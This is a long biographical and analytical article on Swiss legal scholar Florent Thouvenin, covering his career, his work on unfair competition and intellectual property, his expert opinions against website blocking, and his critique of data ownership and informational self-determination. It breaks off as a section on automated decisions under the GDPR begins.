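# Florent Thouvenin: career and work of a Swiss professor of information law

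## Education, doctorate and the path to the Zurich chair

Florent Thouvenin is a Swiss legal scholar who holds the Chair for Information and Communications Law at the University of Zurich. He also chairs the university's Center for Information Technology, Society, and Law (ITSL), has served as a director of its Digital Society Initiative (DSI), and presides over the Swiss Forum for Communications Law. According to the University of Zurich's short profile *Florent Thouvenin*, he works on the legal side of digitalisation, in particular copyright and data protection, and on a Swiss legal framework for artificial intelligence. An earlier University of Zurich profile, also titled *Florent Thouvenin*, lists unfair competition law, the field of his doctorate, among his main areas as well.

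Information law is the body of rules on who may collect, use, pass on or withhold information. No single statute contains it. It includes data protection law, which governs the handling of information about people, and parts of media and telecommunications law. Copyright is a borderline case because it is a right in an intangible good but in practice determines who may copy and distribute texts, pictures and software. The University of Zurich's *Information Law*, on the chair's website, collects international, EU and Swiss sources for the field and leaves intellectual property to a separate heading. Thouvenin has worked on both information law and intellectual property since his first academic job.

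### From student to full professor

Thouvenin studied law in Zurich from 1995 to 2001. He then worked as a research assistant to Reto M. Hilty, an intellectual property scholar, until 2003, according to the University of Zurich's curriculum vitae, the source for most of the dates here. He held this job at two chairs, one for information and technology law at ETH Zurich and one for intellectual property law at the University of Zurich. In 2004 he did a research stay at the Max Planck Institute for Intellectual Property, Competition and Tax Law in Munich.

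He then spent a year as a trainee (*Auditor*) at the District Court of Zurich and another at a business law firm, and took the bar exam of the Canton of Zurich in 2006–2007. From 2007 to 2015 he practised as an attorney at "a leading business law firm in Zurich" (unnamed in his CV). For most of those years he also held academic posts. From 2008 to 2010 he was a senior research fellow at the University of Zurich, working on a Swiss National Science Foundation project on the Swiss Code of Obligations and European contract law.

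In 2010 the University of St. Gallen made him assistant professor for intellectual property and information law, and he directed its Research Center for Information Law until 2014. Research visits took him to Harvard Law School and to the Max Planck Institute for Comparative and International Private Law in Hamburg. In spring 2013 he also taught the intellectual property course in Zurich as a visiting lecturer. He took up the Zurich chair in 2014, first as assistant professor with tenure track, then as associate professor from 2016 and full professor from 2022. *Beförderung von Prof. Dr. Florent Thouvenin zum ordentlichen Professor*, a notice from the University of Zurich's law faculty, dates the last promotion to 1 February 2022, while his CV dates it to March. From 2017 to 2020 he was also an associated fellow of the Collegium Helveticum in Zurich.

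These ranks differ mainly in job security. Under the 2021 version of the *Universitätsordnung der Universität Zürich* (1998), assistant professors have fixed-term posts. Those on tenure track also have a right to be considered for a permanent appointment, but not a right to the appointment itself. Associate and full professors have the same responsibility for research, teaching and services in their subject, and they normally hold a chair and a permanent contract. The University Council, the university's highest body, appoints and promotes them under the Canton of Zurich's *Universitätsgesetz* (1998). Thouvenin held his chair before he reached the permanent ranks.

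The Habilitation is a second major thesis after the doctorate and the traditional qualification for a professorship in German-speaking countries. At Zurich it confers the *venia legendi*, the authority to teach, and the title of *Privatdozent*, according to the University of Zurich's *Habilitations*. A *Privatdozent* has no claim to employment. The law faculty's current rules, the *Habilitationsordnung der Rechtswissenschaftlichen Fakultät der Universität Zürich* (2020), require a written work, normally a monograph, on a subject clearly different from that of the doctorate. The faculty usually commissions two expert reports, at least one of them from outside, and decides on the work. The candidate then gives the faculty a 20-minute lecture on a topic outside the thesis and answers questions. Thouvenin qualified before these rules came into force, so they are only a rough guide to the requirements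 he met.

The university's ordinance treats the Habilitation as one way for future professors to prove their research and teaching ability, and it accepts an equivalent qualification for assistant professors. Thouvenin's Habilitation appeared as a book in 2017, seven years after his first assistant professorship and a year after his promotion to associate professor. The CV gives no date for the Habilitation or the doctorate, so only their years of publication are certain.

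### Two bodies of law about copying

Thouvenin's doctoral thesis concerns the relation between two sets of rules that often apply to the same dispute. One is intellectual property law, which governs exclusive rights in intangible goods. The slides for his Zurich course, *Immaterialgüterrecht* (Thouvenin, 2013), set out the four main rights roughly as follows.

| Right | What it covers | How the owner gets it | How long it lasts |
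|---|---|---|---|
| Patent | Inventions | Application and registration | 20 years from the application |
| Copyright | Works of individual character | Automatically, by creating the work | As a rule, until 70 years after the author's death |
| Design right | The design of products | Application and registration | At most 25 years |
| Trade mark | Signs for goods and services | Application and registration | Ten years at a time, without limit |

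The first three rights cover public goods such as inventions and songs, which any number of people can use at once and which their makers cannot easily keep from others. If everyone may use them freely, society gets the most out of what already exists, but nobody has much reason to produce more. Exclusive rights restore that incentive, and once they expire, everyone can use the invention or song freely. Thouvenin does not count a trade mark as a public good, because two firms cannot both use one sign for the same goods without spoiling it. Trade marks are justified because they save buyers the trouble of searching and make it worthwhile for sellers to build a reputation for quality, so they can last for ever.

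The other set of rules is the UWG, the Swiss Federal Act against Unfair Competition. It forbids certain market conduct, such as misleading customers, disparaging a competitor, causing confusion between products or exploiting someone else's work, but it grants no exclusive rights. A general clause covers other conduct that violates good faith. The separate Cartel Act deals with agreements between competitors, abuse of market power and mergers. Heinemann, Picht and Thouvenin (2025) explain in *Handels- und Wirtschaftsrecht II*, the slides for a commercial law course the three professors share, that the UWG protects the quality of competition, while the Cartel Act protects its quantity.

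Under a well-known Swiss argument, the *Umwegthese* or "detour thesis", the maker of a product cannot sue a copier under the UWG if no patent, copyright, design right or trade mark prevents the copying. Courts, on this view, should not use the UWG as a detour to forbid what the intellectual property statutes allow. The argument has some force, because time limits on patents would mean little if unfair competition law extended the protection indefinitely. But it would also rule out UWG claims where the copier deceives buyers or does something else that has little to do with the reasons for the time limit.

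### The doctoral thesis

Thouvenin took up this problem in *Funktionale Systematisierung von Wettbewerbsrecht (UWG) und Immaterialgüterrechten* ("a functional systematisation of competition law and intellectual property rights"), a 616-page book published in 2007. The bookseller CeDe.ch lists it in a series of the Munich institute he had visited. Rolf H. Weber reviewed it chapter by chapter in the journal *sic!* in 2008, under the same title.

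The word "functional" refers to one side of an old dispute about method. Courts and scholars had long read "good faith" in the UWG as a reference to business morals, the standards of a decent trader. On the functional view, a court looks instead at how the conduct affects competition as a system. The 2025 slides adopt the functional view without reservation, although they acknowledge that most Swiss scholars combine the two approaches. They criticize the moral approach for using rhetoric ("slavish imitation", "parasitic competition") instead of reasons, and for considering suppliers but neglecting customers and the public.

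Functional assessment needs a yardstick, and Thouvenin builds one from a model of what competition requires and what it achieves. Competition requires that participants are free and that the law treats them equally. It achieves three things:

- Buyers' choices steer production, provided that buyers have correct information.
- Income goes to those whose performance the market values, provided that they can make others pay for using it.
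- Innovators and imitators push each other forward, which brings progress.

According to Weber, the test of market conduct then has three steps. A court first examines whether the act promotes or impairs any of these elements. It then weighs the interests of everyone concerned. Finally, it can use the extent of the impairment as a further check. The 2025 slides set out the same steps and add that a legislature can take the first two in the abstract and write specific prohibitions on that basis, but only a court with a particular case before it can judge the extent of the impairment.

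The facts of a Federal Supreme Court case that Heinemann and colleagues use in their course can illustrate the test. A firm claimed the exclusive licence to make and sell certain furniture by Le Corbusier. A competitor sold copies of seven pieces, openly called them copies, and advertised them with pictures from the firm's brochures. Applying the test to these facts is only an example and is not taken from the court's reasoning or the thesis.

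At the first step, selling the copied chair looks acceptable. Buyers who read the word "copy" know what they are getting, so their choices still steer production properly. Progress needs imitators as well as innovators, and the UWG starts from the freedom to imitate. Using the brochure pictures looks worse, because the competitor took finished material that someone else had produced and saved itself the cost. At the second step, the licensee's lost sales count against the competitor, while buyers' access to a cheaper chair and the public interest in price competition count in its favour. The third step would distinguish taking one picture from taking an entire catalogue.

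The copy may infringe copyright even though the UWG does not prohibit it, provided the chair is a work of individual character and its term of protection has not expired. If the term has expired, using the pictures may still be unfair.

Thouvenin concludes that, in general, the UWG and intellectual property law apply cumulatively and a court examines each on its own criteria, because they differ in purpose, in how they give rise to claims and in scope. The UWG supports the model of competition as a whole, while each intellectual property right restricts competition to achieve a narrower aim. The relation is more difficult for trade marks, since the case for restricting competition is weaker where the protected thing is not a public good. Trade marks also overlap with the UWG far more than patents or copyrights do, because both trade mark law and the UWG deal with confusingly similar signs.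 The 2025 slides still treat the two inquiries separately, with trade mark law starting from the sign as registered and the UWG from the sign as actually used and all the circumstances of the case.

Thouvenin could use his model to justify all but one of the basic prohibitions of unfair competition law, which suggests that the model does more than confirm existing law. The exception is the ban on inducing someone to break a contract. Swiss law includes this ban, but on his analysis freedom of competition cannot be the reason for it.

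*Rolf H. Weber, Editor and Author* by Legal Anthology describes Weber as a Zurich professor whose main fields include competition law. He called the thesis impressive and fully agreed with its view of the relation between the two bodies of law. But he asked whether the book needed such a broad account of the foundations, though he granted that its footnotes would save later scholars much searching in older works. He also regretted that a book with so much competition theory left out the Swiss literature on cartel law entirely.

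The second complaint is more serious. Economists had developed the theories mainly for problems of cartel law, and Weber could not always tell which parts mattered for the UWG. He thought a closer discussion of the protection of investments might have helped. If the theory behind the yardstick does not fit the UWG, the first step of the test is weakened. The later slides contain a partial answer, since they treat the UWG and the Cartel Act together and base the test on generally accepted, basic economic insights rather than any particular theory. They also include the objection that the functional approach is too complex for the courts. It remains open whether a judge could apply "impairs progress" more predictably than "offends business morals", and the chair example shows how much weighing is left after the first step.

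### Contract law and the later books

For his Habilitation, Thouvenin moved to contract and company law, which was closer to his 2008–2010 research project than to his work with Hilty. *Der Kooperationsvertrag* examines how the law should treat people who cooperate without founding a firm. Swiss law has a catch-all category for joint undertakings, the simple partnership, in which people combine forces or means for a common purpose. This classification means that partners may own assets together, share losses and be liable to outsiders.

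Thouvenin begins with a history that goes back to the Roman *societas* and a comparison with German, French, British and American law. He then places cooperation on a continuum between contract and partnership, with the cooperation contract as a distinct type near the contract end. The parties to a cooperation contract act with a view to a common purpose, but each performs individually, and their contributions complement one another. They lack the organisation that turns several people into a partnership. Some agreements between shareholders on how to vote are cooperation contracts. If one party fails to perform, the others have the remedies of contract law, and there is no partnership to wind up.

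Thouvenin continued to work on intellectual property throughout. His publication list, the University of Zurich's *Florent Thouvenin* (2026), includes a commentary on the Trade Mark Protection Act that he edited with Michael Noth and Gregor Bühler, first in 2009 and again in 2017. Such commentaries explain a statute article by article, and Swiss lawyers and courts rely on them in daily work. He wrote the part on Articles 14 to 16 alone and co-wrote others. He also co-wrote the first three editions of a revision textbook on intellectual property with Marcel Bircher and Roland Fischer, which Abegg and Marmy-Brändli (2023) took over for the fourth.

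He then wrote a textbook alone. *Immaterialgüterrecht* (2025) covers all of Swiss intellectual property law, focusing on the four rights in the table above, and is aimed primarily at students, according to the retailer Galaxus's description, *DiKE Immaterialgüterrecht*. As of April 2026, his commentary on five articles of the Copyright Act, including Article 19 on private use, was still forthcoming.

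## Leading the ITSL and working in the Digital Society Initiative

The university opened a new research centre for the field, the ITSL, a year after Thouvenin took up his Zurich chair. It succeeded the *Zentrum für Informations- und Kommunikationsrecht* ("centre for information and communications law"), which Rolf H. Weber, the reviewer of Thouvenin's thesis, had founded in 1998. Legal Anthology also describes Weber as co-founder and director of the ITSL. Thouvenin's *Publikationsliste* (2026) lists two earlier volumes that he and Weber edited together, one on data protection in 2012, when Thouvenin was still in St. Gallen, and one on big data in 2014.

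The ITSL argues that information technology develops quickly, that its effects on society are hard to foresee, and that the law can respond properly only once somebody has identified the opportunities and risks in broad terms. In its view, lawyers cannot do this alone, so it brings in experts from computer science, philosophy, communication, economics, psychology, sociology, geography and ethics. The centre belongs to the Faculty of Law, but three other faculties take part.

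Thouvenin chairs the executive board, whose other members are Weber, the computer scientist Abraham Bernstein, the communication scholar Michael Latzer and the sociologist Katja Rost, according to ITSL's *Executive board*. He edits the centre's book series with Weber and has co-written several of its opinions and reports. The centre also has an academic managing director, whose duties include leading research projects, helping with commissioned studies and teaching, according to the University of Zurich's job advertisement *Academic Managing Director / Postdoctoral Research Fellow*.

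Public bodies and associations commission much of the advisory work. The ITSL wrote a study for the Swiss Federal Institute of Intellectual Property (IPI), which used it in a 2020 report to the government. It also wrote a technical paper on data use in schools for the education agency educa.ch and, with a research centre on the public sphere, a report on disinformation for the Federal Office of Communications. Lawyers and computer scientists divided the work on two other pieces of advice, one on website blocking and one on cloud services.

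### Website blocking and copyright

Access providers, the companies that connect customers to the internet, block a website by stopping their customers from reaching it, while the site itself stays online. In 2016 no Swiss statute required them to do this, although they voluntarily blocked child pornography sites that were on an official list. Bills on gambling, telecommunications and copyright were about to introduce such a requirement.

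Thouvenin and Burkhard Stiller, a Zurich professor of computer networks, addressed the gambling bill in *Gutachten* (2016), an 18-page expert opinion. According to the University of Zurich's *Internet Blocking*, they doubted that blocking was effective. Stiller and his colleague Thomas Bocek then presented the technical side at a parliamentary group's hearing in Bern in December 2016.

The government's preliminary copyright draft of December 2015 would have let rights holders ask the IPI to put a website on a blocking list. Swiss access providers would then have had to block the site at the rights holder's expense. This applied only if the site offered works in an obviously unlawful way, its host was abroad or concealed its location, and the same works were lawfully available to people in Switzerland. The draft met strong criticism, and a working group dropped the provision as part of a compromise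 in March 2017.

In *Keine Netzsperren im Urheberrecht* ("no website blocking in copyright law"), Thouvenin, Stiller and colleagues (2017) asked whether a blocking provision would work and be compatible with the constitution and copyright law. They concluded that Switzerland should do without one. They published after the compromise because they expected rights holders to renew the demand in parliament and thought the new gambling law might make blocking seem normal in other fields. The University of Zurich's *Center for Information Technology, Society, and Law (ITSL)* gives network blocking as an example of the opinions it writes for authorities and associations, but neither the article nor the title page and preliminary remarks of the 2016 opinion name a client.

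The legal analysis starts from a milder blocking rule than the government's. Under it, the authority hears website operators and providers before ordering a block, and users and consumer organisations can object. Except in urgent cases, the rights holder must first ask for the works to be removed. The authority can also refuse a block that would cause too much collateral damage.

Stiller and Bocek's technical analysis covers three methods.

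| Method | What the provider does | How users get round it | Risk to lawful content |
|---|---|---|---|
| IP address block | Stops forwarding data to or from a server's numerical address | A virtual private network or the anonymity network Tor | Other websites at the same address |
| DNS block | Redirects requests for a domain name | A different name server, or the numerical address itself | A filter for "sex" also catches the German word *betriebsextern* ("external to the company") |
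| Application filter or proxy server | Searches the transmitted data for unwanted content | Encryption, which already protected more than half of page visits | Depends on the filter's criteria |

Thouvenin and colleagues conclude that filters are largely useless from the start and that people with very little technical knowledge can evade IP and DNS blocks. Their summary's description of blocking as "technically ineffective" is too strong, because people who can evade a block often do not bother, and they themselves cite foreign studies in which blocking kept most users away.

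Their reply is that private users of unlicensed sites break the law in the countries studied, and fear of sanctions may explain some of the effect. In Switzerland, according to the clearly prevailing view, anyone may download a work for private use even if the source is illegal. An accurate warning page would have to state that the operator is acting unlawfully but that visitors may use the site, which would deter few of them.

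The private-use rule is also central to the constitutional argument. Blocking restricts fundamental rights, including users' freedom of information and providers' economic freedom, so it has to be proportionate. It must first be suitable, which is a low standard that blocking probably meets because it would deter some users. It is more doubtful that blocking is necessary. Deleting the works at the source is preferable, but operators abroad can hide or move. Nobody had tried informing users instead, although browser security increasingly prevents providers from redirecting them to an information page.

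Finally, the burden on those affected must be reasonable, and the proposal fails this test. Users would lose access to content they may legally use and that some already pay for through a levy on storage media. Mistaken blocks would also harm operators of lawful sites. A block on hard pornography is easier to defend because nobody has a legitimate interest in accessing content that is itself illegal.

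In its 2014 *UPC Telekabel* judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union had accepted blocking orders in principle. Thouvenin and his colleagues see no real conflict with their own result, because the court assumed that users' access to the works was unlawful.

Their copyright argument begins with who can be liable. Swiss copyright law gives rights holders claims against those who infringe or take part in an infringement, and an access provider does neither. Its customers act lawfully, so they commit no infringement that it could assist. The foreign operator infringes copyright by putting the work online, whether or not any Swiss customer opens it, so the provider takes no part in that infringement either. Blocking would therefore impose duties on companies that have not infringed copyright.

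Blocking would also prevent in practice what the Copyright Act allows. Thouvenin and colleagues write that parliament can either keep the private-use rule and forgo blocking, or openly restrict the rule. They add that a restriction would do little for rights holders, because streaming would remain lawful as temporary copying.

Other lawyers disagreed. K.-P. Uhlig argued that access providers are part of the chain through which works reach the public online and so contribute to infringements. Thouvenin and colleagues reply that, on this view, providers would be responsible for every copyright infringement on the internet. In an unpublished opinion for the record industry association IFPI Switzerland, F. Uhlmann wrote that blocking was suitable and that legal remedies after the block were sufficient.

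A defender of blocking could also deny the contradiction. Parliament might leave private users alone because policing them is intrusive, and still want to block the sites that supply them. Whether that is inconsistent depends on whether the private-use rule gives users a right of access or only protects them from claims. The article treats it more or less as a right, and much of the case against blocking depends on that reading.

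### Cloud services for lawyers

According to ITSL's *Legal opinions and studies*, the Swiss Bar Association commissioned the opinion on lawyers' use of cloud services in the summer of 2018, and the results went to a conference of the presidents of the cantonal bar associations that November.

A lawyer who stores files in the cloud puts clients' secrets on another company's computers, possibly in another country. Swiss criminal law punishes lawyers who disclose such secrets, and the same duty of professional secrecy binds their auxiliaries, such as secretaries. Much therefore depends on whether a cloud provider counts as an auxiliary or an outsider. Encryption matters too, since a provider that cannot read a file learns much less from storing it.

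Answering these questions requires expertise in criminal law and computer science as well as information law. Thouvenin published the 2019 book on the subject with Stiller and Christian Schwarzenegger, a Zurich professor of criminal law who works on cybercrime. The book has a German and a French title. In the same year, the three of them and Damian George published a short article in the *Anwaltsrevue*, a journal for practising lawyers.

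### Director at the Digital Society Initiative

The DSI is the University of Zurich's cross-faculty programme on digitalisation, and the ITSL is one of its partners. Thouvenin's role at the DSI is harder to date than his role at the ITSL. The author note to the 2017 blocking article lists him as a director of the DSI. So does a profile on the University of Zurich's blockchain website, which also mentions his fellowship at the Collegium Helveticum and so probably dates from 2017 to 2020. His newer profile as full professor, a rank he has held since 2022, lists the ITSL and the Swiss Forum for Communications Law but not the DSI.

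He was therefore a director by 2017 and had probably left the post by the time of the newer profile, though a short profile can omit a current position. None of these pages gives his start or end date.

Abraham Bernstein was managing director of the DSI in August 2019, according to a set of short biographies from the University of Zurich (2019), although the heading above his entry is only "Director". Most likely, the DSI had several directors, Thouvenin among them, and Bernstein was the one who ran it. At the ITSL, Thouvenin was chair and Bernstein was a member of the board.

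### Data in the pandemic

In spring 2020, governments were considering smartphone apps that would warn people who had been near someone infected with the coronavirus. On 2 May, Thouvenin and Eszter Hargittai published an article about these apps in the *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* (NZZ), a Zurich daily. According to its headline, large parts of the population were willing to use a tracking app if the federal government and the cantons issued it. This condition made acceptance depend on trust in the issuer as well as on the technology. Stated willingness is also weaker evidence of acceptance than actual use. In a July interview with the NZZ, Thouvenin said that many people seemed to fear that the app would intrude on their privacy and that someone could monitor them.

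On 13 May, Thouvenin, Bernstein and Viktor von Wyl published a second article with a broader subject, *Daten nutzen, denn Daten nützen* (roughly "use data, because data are useful"). In 2021 Thouvenin and Bernstein contributed a chapter whose title describes the pandemic as an information crisis to a book on Switzerland after the pandemic.

In September 2022, Thouvenin and eight co-authors, again including Bernstein and von Wyl, proposed new rules in a "call for action" on governance mechanisms for access to data and their use in public health crises. A version followed in the online law journal *Jusletter* in October. The focus had moved from one app to how authorities and researchers obtain data in a crisis. The case for settling this beforehand is fairly clear, since an emergency leaves little time to negotiate who may see which health data and for what purpose.

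Little of this can be shown to be DSI work. The 2022 call appeared on the ITSL's website, and the ITSL's *Sitemap* lists a project on governance mechanisms among the centre's own research. Thouvenin's publication list gives co-authors for the newspaper articles and the book chapter but no institution. Bernstein's part in them shows that two DSI directors worked together, but not that the work was a DSI project.

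### The Forum and the journals

The Swiss Forum for Communications Law brings academics and practitioners together. The University of Zurich gives no starting date for Thouvenin's presidency. At the Forum's sixteenth copyright conference, experts from both groups discussed the revision of the Copyright Act, and Uhlig made his argument about access providers.

The report on that conference appeared in 2017 in *sic!*, the Swiss journal for intellectual property, information and competition law, which published the blocking article later that year. Thouvenin has written for the journal since 2003, at first mostly notes on court decisions. In 2017 its editors included Reto M. Hilty, for whom Thouvenin had worked as a research assistant, but not Thouvenin himself. By April 2026 Thouvenin was one of its ten editors, and Hilty was no longer listed.

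He also co-edits the *Schweizerische Zeitschrift für Wirtschafts- und Finanzmarktrecht* (SZW), a journal of business and financial market law, which is closer to the subject of his Habilitation. He edits a book series on media and intellectual property law with Hilty, Manfred Rehbinder and Cyrill P. Rigamonti.

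## Who should control data: his critique of data ownership and self-determination

Data protection law applies only to personal data, meaning information about an identified or identifiable person. In Switzerland the main statute is the Federal Act on Data Protection, whose fully revised version took effect in September 2023. In the EU it is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018.

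The GDPR forbids processing personal data unless there is a legal basis, such as consent, a contract or a legitimate interest, but Swiss law allows private companies to process such data as long as they respect certain principles. For example, they must act in good faith, process no more data than they need, keep the data secure and use them only for purposes that people could recognise. A company that violates a principle must justify this by consent, an overriding interest or a statute. Swiss federal authorities almost always need a statutory basis.

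Two ideas are meant to give people the greater control over data that many want. Thouvenin has become sceptical of data ownership, a property-like right that would let its holder exclude others from using data. He rejects informational self-determination, the idea that each person should decide how others use information about them.

### The case for owning data

People demand data ownership largely because personal data are worth money. They provide their data in exchange for services such as Google and WhatsApp, and ownership would seem to entitle them to a share of that money. In 2014 Fathi Derder, a member of the Swiss parliament, proposed writing into the constitution that data are the property of the person concerned, and committees of both chambers backed the initiative. According to datenrecht.ch, the lawyer Martin Eckert argued in 2016 that digital data already qualify as things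 under Swiss property law. The lawyer Fezer (2016), in *Dateneigentum*, instead favoured a new intellectual property right in the information that people's behaviour generates.

*Wem gehören meine Daten?* ("Who owns my data?"), the written version of Thouvenin's inaugural lecture in Zurich, began with the intuition behind proposals for data ownership (Thouvenin, 2017). If people are their own masters and own what they produce, as John Locke argued, they should own their data too. Thouvenin replied that people do not really produce their data. Data are a by-product of behaviour and become usable only because a company collects and stores them, so the law could just as well give them to the company.

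He also doubted that owners would earn much. Google's annual revenue came to roughly 40 dollars per user, and Facebook, IBM and Microsoft had paid between 12 and about 60 dollars per person for companies with large data collections. These figures probably overstate the value of the data, since a buyer also gets software, staff and a brand.

Ownership has a negative side, the power to exclude others, and a positive side, the power to use, transfer or pledge the thing. In 2017 Thouvenin thought data protection law already provided most of the negative side, because people could usually refuse or withdraw consent. The positive side was missing, and he sketched two ways of adding it.

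In the first design, the person owns the information and the company owns only the recording of it, so the company needs permission to use its own files. But ownership is transferable, so the company could buy the person's right and forbid that person to use the data. In the second design, the person and the company both own only the recording. Anyone who collects the same information independently may use it, and a company that wants sole control has to buy out the person concerned. Thouvenin considered the second design conceivable.

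Either design would have to fit with data protection law. If ownership came "on top" of that law, a company might buy a person's ownership right while the person kept the legal right to object. Each could then block the other, and nobody could use the data. If ownership came "instead", the law would have to drop the principles of proportionality and purpose limitation for companies, as well as claims to deletion. Thouvenin wrote that this perhaps went too far, and he left the basic question to further research.

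Thouvenin's one firm recommendation was that people should be able to bind themselves irrevocably by contract to the use of their personal data, so that companies could rely on their consent. In 2010 the Swiss Federal Supreme Court had held that a woman could do this for erotic photographs of her, because the interests involved were mainly economic. He called binding contracts an almost indisputably correct step. That is hard to accept, because few people can foresee what a company will do with their data in ten years, and he himself later used this difficulty as an argument against self-determination.

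### From ownership to access

Over the next two years Thouvenin worked on the subject with Rolf H. Weber and Alfred Früh, and the tone of his work changed. His publication list includes a December 2017 article with Weber on whether data ownership is needed. In April 2018 the three published a newspaper article with "Trojan horse" in the headline as a description of data ownership. They set out their wider approach in *Elemente einer Datenpolitik* ("elements of a data policy") in 2019.

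In his slides for a talk in April 2019, Thouvenin (2019) still gave practical problems as reasons for ownership, such as what happens to data when the holder loses them, dies or goes bankrupt. He also repeated the danger of stalemate if ownership is added to data protection law, and warned of a complete loss of control if it replaces that law, which is a sharper warning than any in the 2017 article. By 2023 he thought it beyond dispute that the production of personal data needs no extra incentive, which removes the usual justification for intellectual property rights. His view moved from treating ownership as an open question to scepticism, although the outlines of both objections were there from the start.

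The Berlin think tank interface had similar doubts. Its economic analysis found it very questionable whether ownership would make data markets more efficient, partly because it is often hard to exclude others from using data.

The alternative to data ownership is a right of access. An owner can stop others from using data, while the holder of an access right can only demand a copy. If a runner moves five years of training data from one fitness app to another, the first company keeps its copy and both companies can use the data. This suits data, which many people can use at once. In December 2017, Weber and Thouvenin wrote an expert opinion on whether Switzerland could introduce data portability, the right to receive one's data in a usable format and pass them on. The GDPR already contained such a right, and the revised Swiss Data Protection Act now does too.

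Portability covers only personal data. In *Zuordnung von Sachdaten*, written for the IPI, Thouvenin and Früh (2020) examined the separate questions raised by machine readings and other non-personal data. Access rights also help only people who use them. Two Swiss cooperatives, MIDATA for health data and POSMO for mobility data, let people manage their own data, but Thouvenin reports that hardly anyone uses such services.

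### Informational self-determination

Thouvenin first asked whether informational self-determination was a convincing rationale for data protection law in a 2021 article in the journal JIPITEC. In December 2022 he raised the question with a less academic audience, at a festival run by the Swiss digital rights group Digitale Gesellschaft. His slides, *Recht auf informationelle Selbstbestimmung?!*, give the standard definition and then add "echt jetzt?" ("seriously?") (Thouvenin, 2022). He published the full argument in *Informationelle Selbstbestimmung* (Thouvenin, 2023), whose three parts, named in the subtitle, are intuition, illusion and implosion.

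The first part is historical. In 1983 the German Federal Constitutional Court struck down a census law. It reasoned that people who cannot tell what others know about them may not feel free to plan and decide. It derived from this a right to decide, in principle, on the disclosure and use of one's personal data. The court immediately added that nobody has absolute control over "their" data, because information about a person also reflects social reality.

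The Swiss government cited this judgment in 1988 when it proposed the first data protection act. In 2002, in a case about a DNA profile, the Federal Supreme Court found a fundamental right to informational self-determination in Article 13 of the Swiss constitution, whose wording protects people only against "misuse" of their data. According to Thouvenin, neither the government nor the court ever gave reasons of its own. In 2003 the court relied on a commentary by Rainer J. Schweizer, who claimed the court had recognised the right in 1987. Thouvenin checked the two 1987 decisions and found that they mention neither the term nor a fundamental right.

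The German court narrowed its position in 2019, when it heard the complaint of a convicted murderer who wanted old press reports about him removed from an online archive. It held that the right gives people a say in how others use their data, but not comprehensive power over that use. Thouvenin concludes that the Swiss case law has lost its only foundation. This goes too far, because the passage he relies on concerns disputes between private parties, where the other side has freedoms of its own, and so has little bearing on the state. His complaint about missing reasons is better founded, though a right can be sound even if a court has explained it badly.

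In the second part, Thouvenin asks whether Swiss law gives people this power. He argues that, apart from a few minor exceptions, it cannot do so when federal authorities process data. The authorities may process data only if a statute permits it, and if one does, the person has no say.

People can consent or object when private companies process their data, but an overriding interest can defeat an objection. To find out how much consent matters, Thouvenin used a survey of 45 large Swiss companies, conducted by an association for corporate data protection. The companies checked for a justification or legal basis in about 60 per cent of their processing operations. Slightly under a quarter of these rested on consent, which is less than 15 per cent of all operations. The sample is small and the companies estimated the figures themselves, but consent would be the normal case only if the result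 were far off.

This is a bigger change of mind than the one about ownership. In 2017 Thouvenin accepted the fundamental right and agreed that the wording of Article 13 was too narrow. He also wrote that companies regularly needed consent, so he thought people already had something close to ownership. Six years later he took the wording seriously and treated consent as the exception.

The third part argues that the law should not give people such a power even if it could. Thouvenin has three reasons:

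- All human interaction involves processing information about others. A local bookseller remembers what her customers read and can afford, and nobody thinks the customers should control her memory. Paper and computers create additional risks, which justify rules on transparency and security, but not a right to decide.
- People rarely use the control they have. A third of the surveyed companies receive fewer than ten requests a year from people exercising their data protection rights. Compliance is expensive, and Thouvenin thinks the useful research and products that never appear cost society even more, though he concedes that reliable figures are lacking.
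- Data are by nature public goods, like inventions and songs. As in his doctoral work on exclusive rights, he concludes that restrictions need a justification, such as a market failure or a harm. He sees no market failure here. Discrimination and manipulation are real harms, but people cannot predict which use of their data will lead to them, so a right to decide would hardly help.

### Privacy instead of control

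Thouvenin would base data protection law on the protection of privacy, which Article 13 already guarantees. The state could still process personal data only if it had a statutory basis, served a public interest and acted proportionately. He would count a breach of the data protection principles as "misuse". Rules largely outside data protection law would deal with discrimination and manipulation. He would also give people a share in the economic value of their data, through rights to obtain a copy of it and to transfer it. Transparency and data security would support these aims.

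Much then depends on what privacy means, which Thouvenin only outlines. In his view, privacy matters above all between people, and he leaves open whether a person can have privacy against a machine. Most people do not seem to mind having intimate data on a cloud server as long as no human can look at it. But he would also protect people against large accumulations of data held by the state or big companies, even if no human ever reads the data.

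His proposal keeps more individual control than the word "implosion" suggests. He writes that most people find it essential to decide which information about them other people can see. He also wants people to be able to object to a company's use of their data, or to allow it for payment, unless the company has an overriding interest.

### The defenders' reply

The 1983 judgment already contains the best answer to Thouvenin's argument about the state. The court gave people the right to decide "in principle" and allowed restrictions in the overriding public interest. Other fundamental rights work in the same way. A statute can permit the police to enter a home against the owner's will, but nobody infers that the right to one's home has no field of application, because that right is why the police need the statute. Thouvenin accepts that some fundamental right must play this role for data, so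 where the state is concerned, the two sides disagree mainly about what to call it.

The defenders have more to say about private companies. The introduction to *Die Zukunft von Privatheit und Selbstbestimmung* ("the future of privacy and self-determination") cites the court's warning that integrated systems can combine separate collections into a nearly complete picture of a person, who cannot adequately check whether it is correct or how others use it. A bookseller relying on memory cannot do this. According to a review published by the German civil rights group Humanistische Union, the right needs a wide range of legal and technical safeguards to be effective. On that view, the many duties in the Swiss Act that do not mention consent implement the right, whereas Thouvenin counts them as evidence that parliament never adopted it.

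In *The Right to Informational Self-Determination and the Value of Self-Development*, Antoinette Rouvroy and Yves Poullet defend the right as a condition of personal development and democracy. They cite Cass Sunstein's observation that societies protect dissent mostly for their own benefit. This is probably the strongest reply to the argument from costs, because it means the number of requests a company receives is a poor measure of the right's value. Someone who never asks for a copy of their file may still speak more freely because others cannot use the file as they like. None of these works answers Thouvenin's study directly.

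Thouvenin and his opponents still disagree about who must justify themselves. He would allow data to be used freely unless there is a reason to restrict it, while they put the person first and require a reason to use that person's data. His position depends on whether specific bans can cover the harms. If the people affected cannot foresee discrimination or manipulation, a legislature may not foresee it either, and a general right would then be useful as a fallback.

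### Automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR raises the same question of who has to act first. It gives people the right "not to be subject to" decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent.

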